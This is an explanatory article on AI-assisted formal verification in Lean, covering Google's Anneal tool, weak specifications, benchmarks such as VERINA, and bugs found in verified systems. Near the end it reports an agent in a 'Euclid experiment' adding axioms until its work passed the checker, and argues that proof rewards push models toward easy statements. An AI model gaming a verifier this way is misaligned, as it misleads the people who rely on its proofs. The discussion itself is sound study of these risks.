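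Google's tool Anneal is meant for unsafe Rust, which accounts for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to the same slides. Programmers normally justify their unsafe code in a comment. With Anneal, they write a formal specification in the comment instead, and a person or an AI system proves in Lean that the code meets it. If the code calls something Anneal can't analyze, programmers may state its behaviour as an axiom.

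Google's *Anneal* is meant to produce a receipt for each program, listing what has been proved in Lean, what is only assumed and what has failed. The receipt would serve the same purpose for code as Lean's list of axioms does for a theorem. One for lean-zip would have helped readers, because it would have listed both the archive code and the runtime.

Anneal, which Google released as alpha software on December 8, 2026, can't yet do much of this. IT之家's *谷歌开源Rust形式化验证工具Anneal，尝试用数学证明代码内存安全* (2026) reports that by default the tool handles only code without pointers, which leaves out much of what makes Rust code unsafe. An experimental mode accepts raw pointers but doesn't fully model what happens when two pointers refer to the same memory. Nobody outside Google has audited the tool. Google recommends it for finding bugs, but not yet for proving that there are none.

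### Weak specifications

Lean can't detect that a specification is too weak, just as it can't detect that a theorem is vacuous. For example, beginners often specify only that a sorting program's output must be in increasing order, but a program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same entries as the input, each the same number of times.

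In some benchmarks, a model must write the code, the specification and the proof together. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported on one of these, VeriBench, in late 2025. Each of its 113 tasks starts from a short Python program or its description, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced Lean files that compiled for 12.5% of them. VERINA, another 2025 benchmark, has 189 tasks and scores each part separately. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4%, a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for 51.0%, and a successful proof for 3.6%.

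These models are long out of date, so the figures for compiling and proving are of historical interest only. lean-zip followed within months, and models have since formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. The 51% deserves more attention, because there is less reason to expect specifications to have improved as fast as proofs. A failure to find a proof is obvious, and training against Lean steadily reduces such failures, but Lean gives no signal when a specification is too weak.

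Weak specifications leave real errors undetected in code people use. Kani is a checker for Rust that by default looks for general faults such as overflows and invalid memory access. In *Kani*, Zech (2026) reports on industrial projects where earlier checks had shown only that the code never stopped with an error. Extending the specifications to cover what the code should compute revealed six previously unknown bugs.

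de Moura expects AI systems to draft specifications too, but thinks that a person will still have to read each one and confirm that it is what they meant. That is reasonable for a round-trip theorem. It is harder for a specification with hundreds of definitions, where the reader is in the same position as someone checking the sporadic groups.

### The faults of 2017

People were making mistakes of this kind long before AI wrote any proofs. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent when messages go missing. The developers of all three, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, had proved them correct. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

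| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, files and libraries | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocol | 0 |

Chapar's proof, for example, took for granted that the network never delivers a message twice, which real networks sometimes do.

AI-written verified code shows the same pattern so far. lean-zip's crash came from unverified code next to the verified part, and its memory fault came from the runtime underneath. The false Collatz disproof exploited a fault in a verification tool. Two tools also missed a problem in human-written proofs. De Moura reports that a group in Singapore found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of a protocol called Rabia while verifying the protocol with a new tool built on Lean.

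The comparison rests on very few programs, and the only published attack on lean-zip lasted one night. I would expect AI-written code to do worse in one case, when the same system also writes the specification, because rewarding a model for finished proofs also rewards it for choosing statements that are easy to prove. In the Euclid experiment, the agent added axioms until its work passed the checker.

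### A program's purpose

Mathematicians usually agree on the statement of an important theorem before anyone proves it. Mathlib already contained the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem when Claude formalized a proof, so nobody could adjust it to fit the proof. Some software also has a published reference, such as zlib's format or the official standards for cryptographic algorithms. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company translates such a standard into a formal specification and the Rust code of its cryptographic library into a model, then proves that the two agree. Anyone who doubts the specification can compare it with the standard.

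Most programs have no written specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. An online shop that lets a customer use the same voucher twice has such a bug, even though it may never crash or misuse memory. To prove that a voucher can't be reused, somebody first has to write down that it is good for one purchase, and then decide what happens when the customer cancels the order, which the developers may never have discussed.

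Even an official standard can leave out something that matters. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library rewritten by AI that returns the right output for every input but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker who measures the time can learn about the key. A specification that covers only inputs and outputs allows this, so the library could still be proved to meet it. Mathematical proofs don't have this problem because theorems have no running time.

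For a medical device or a voting system, people may also disagree about what the program should do. De Moura thinks a public formal specification at least makes such disagreements visible, whereas in ordinary software the choice is hidden in the code. This works only if the people affected can read the specification, or have someone they trust read it for them.
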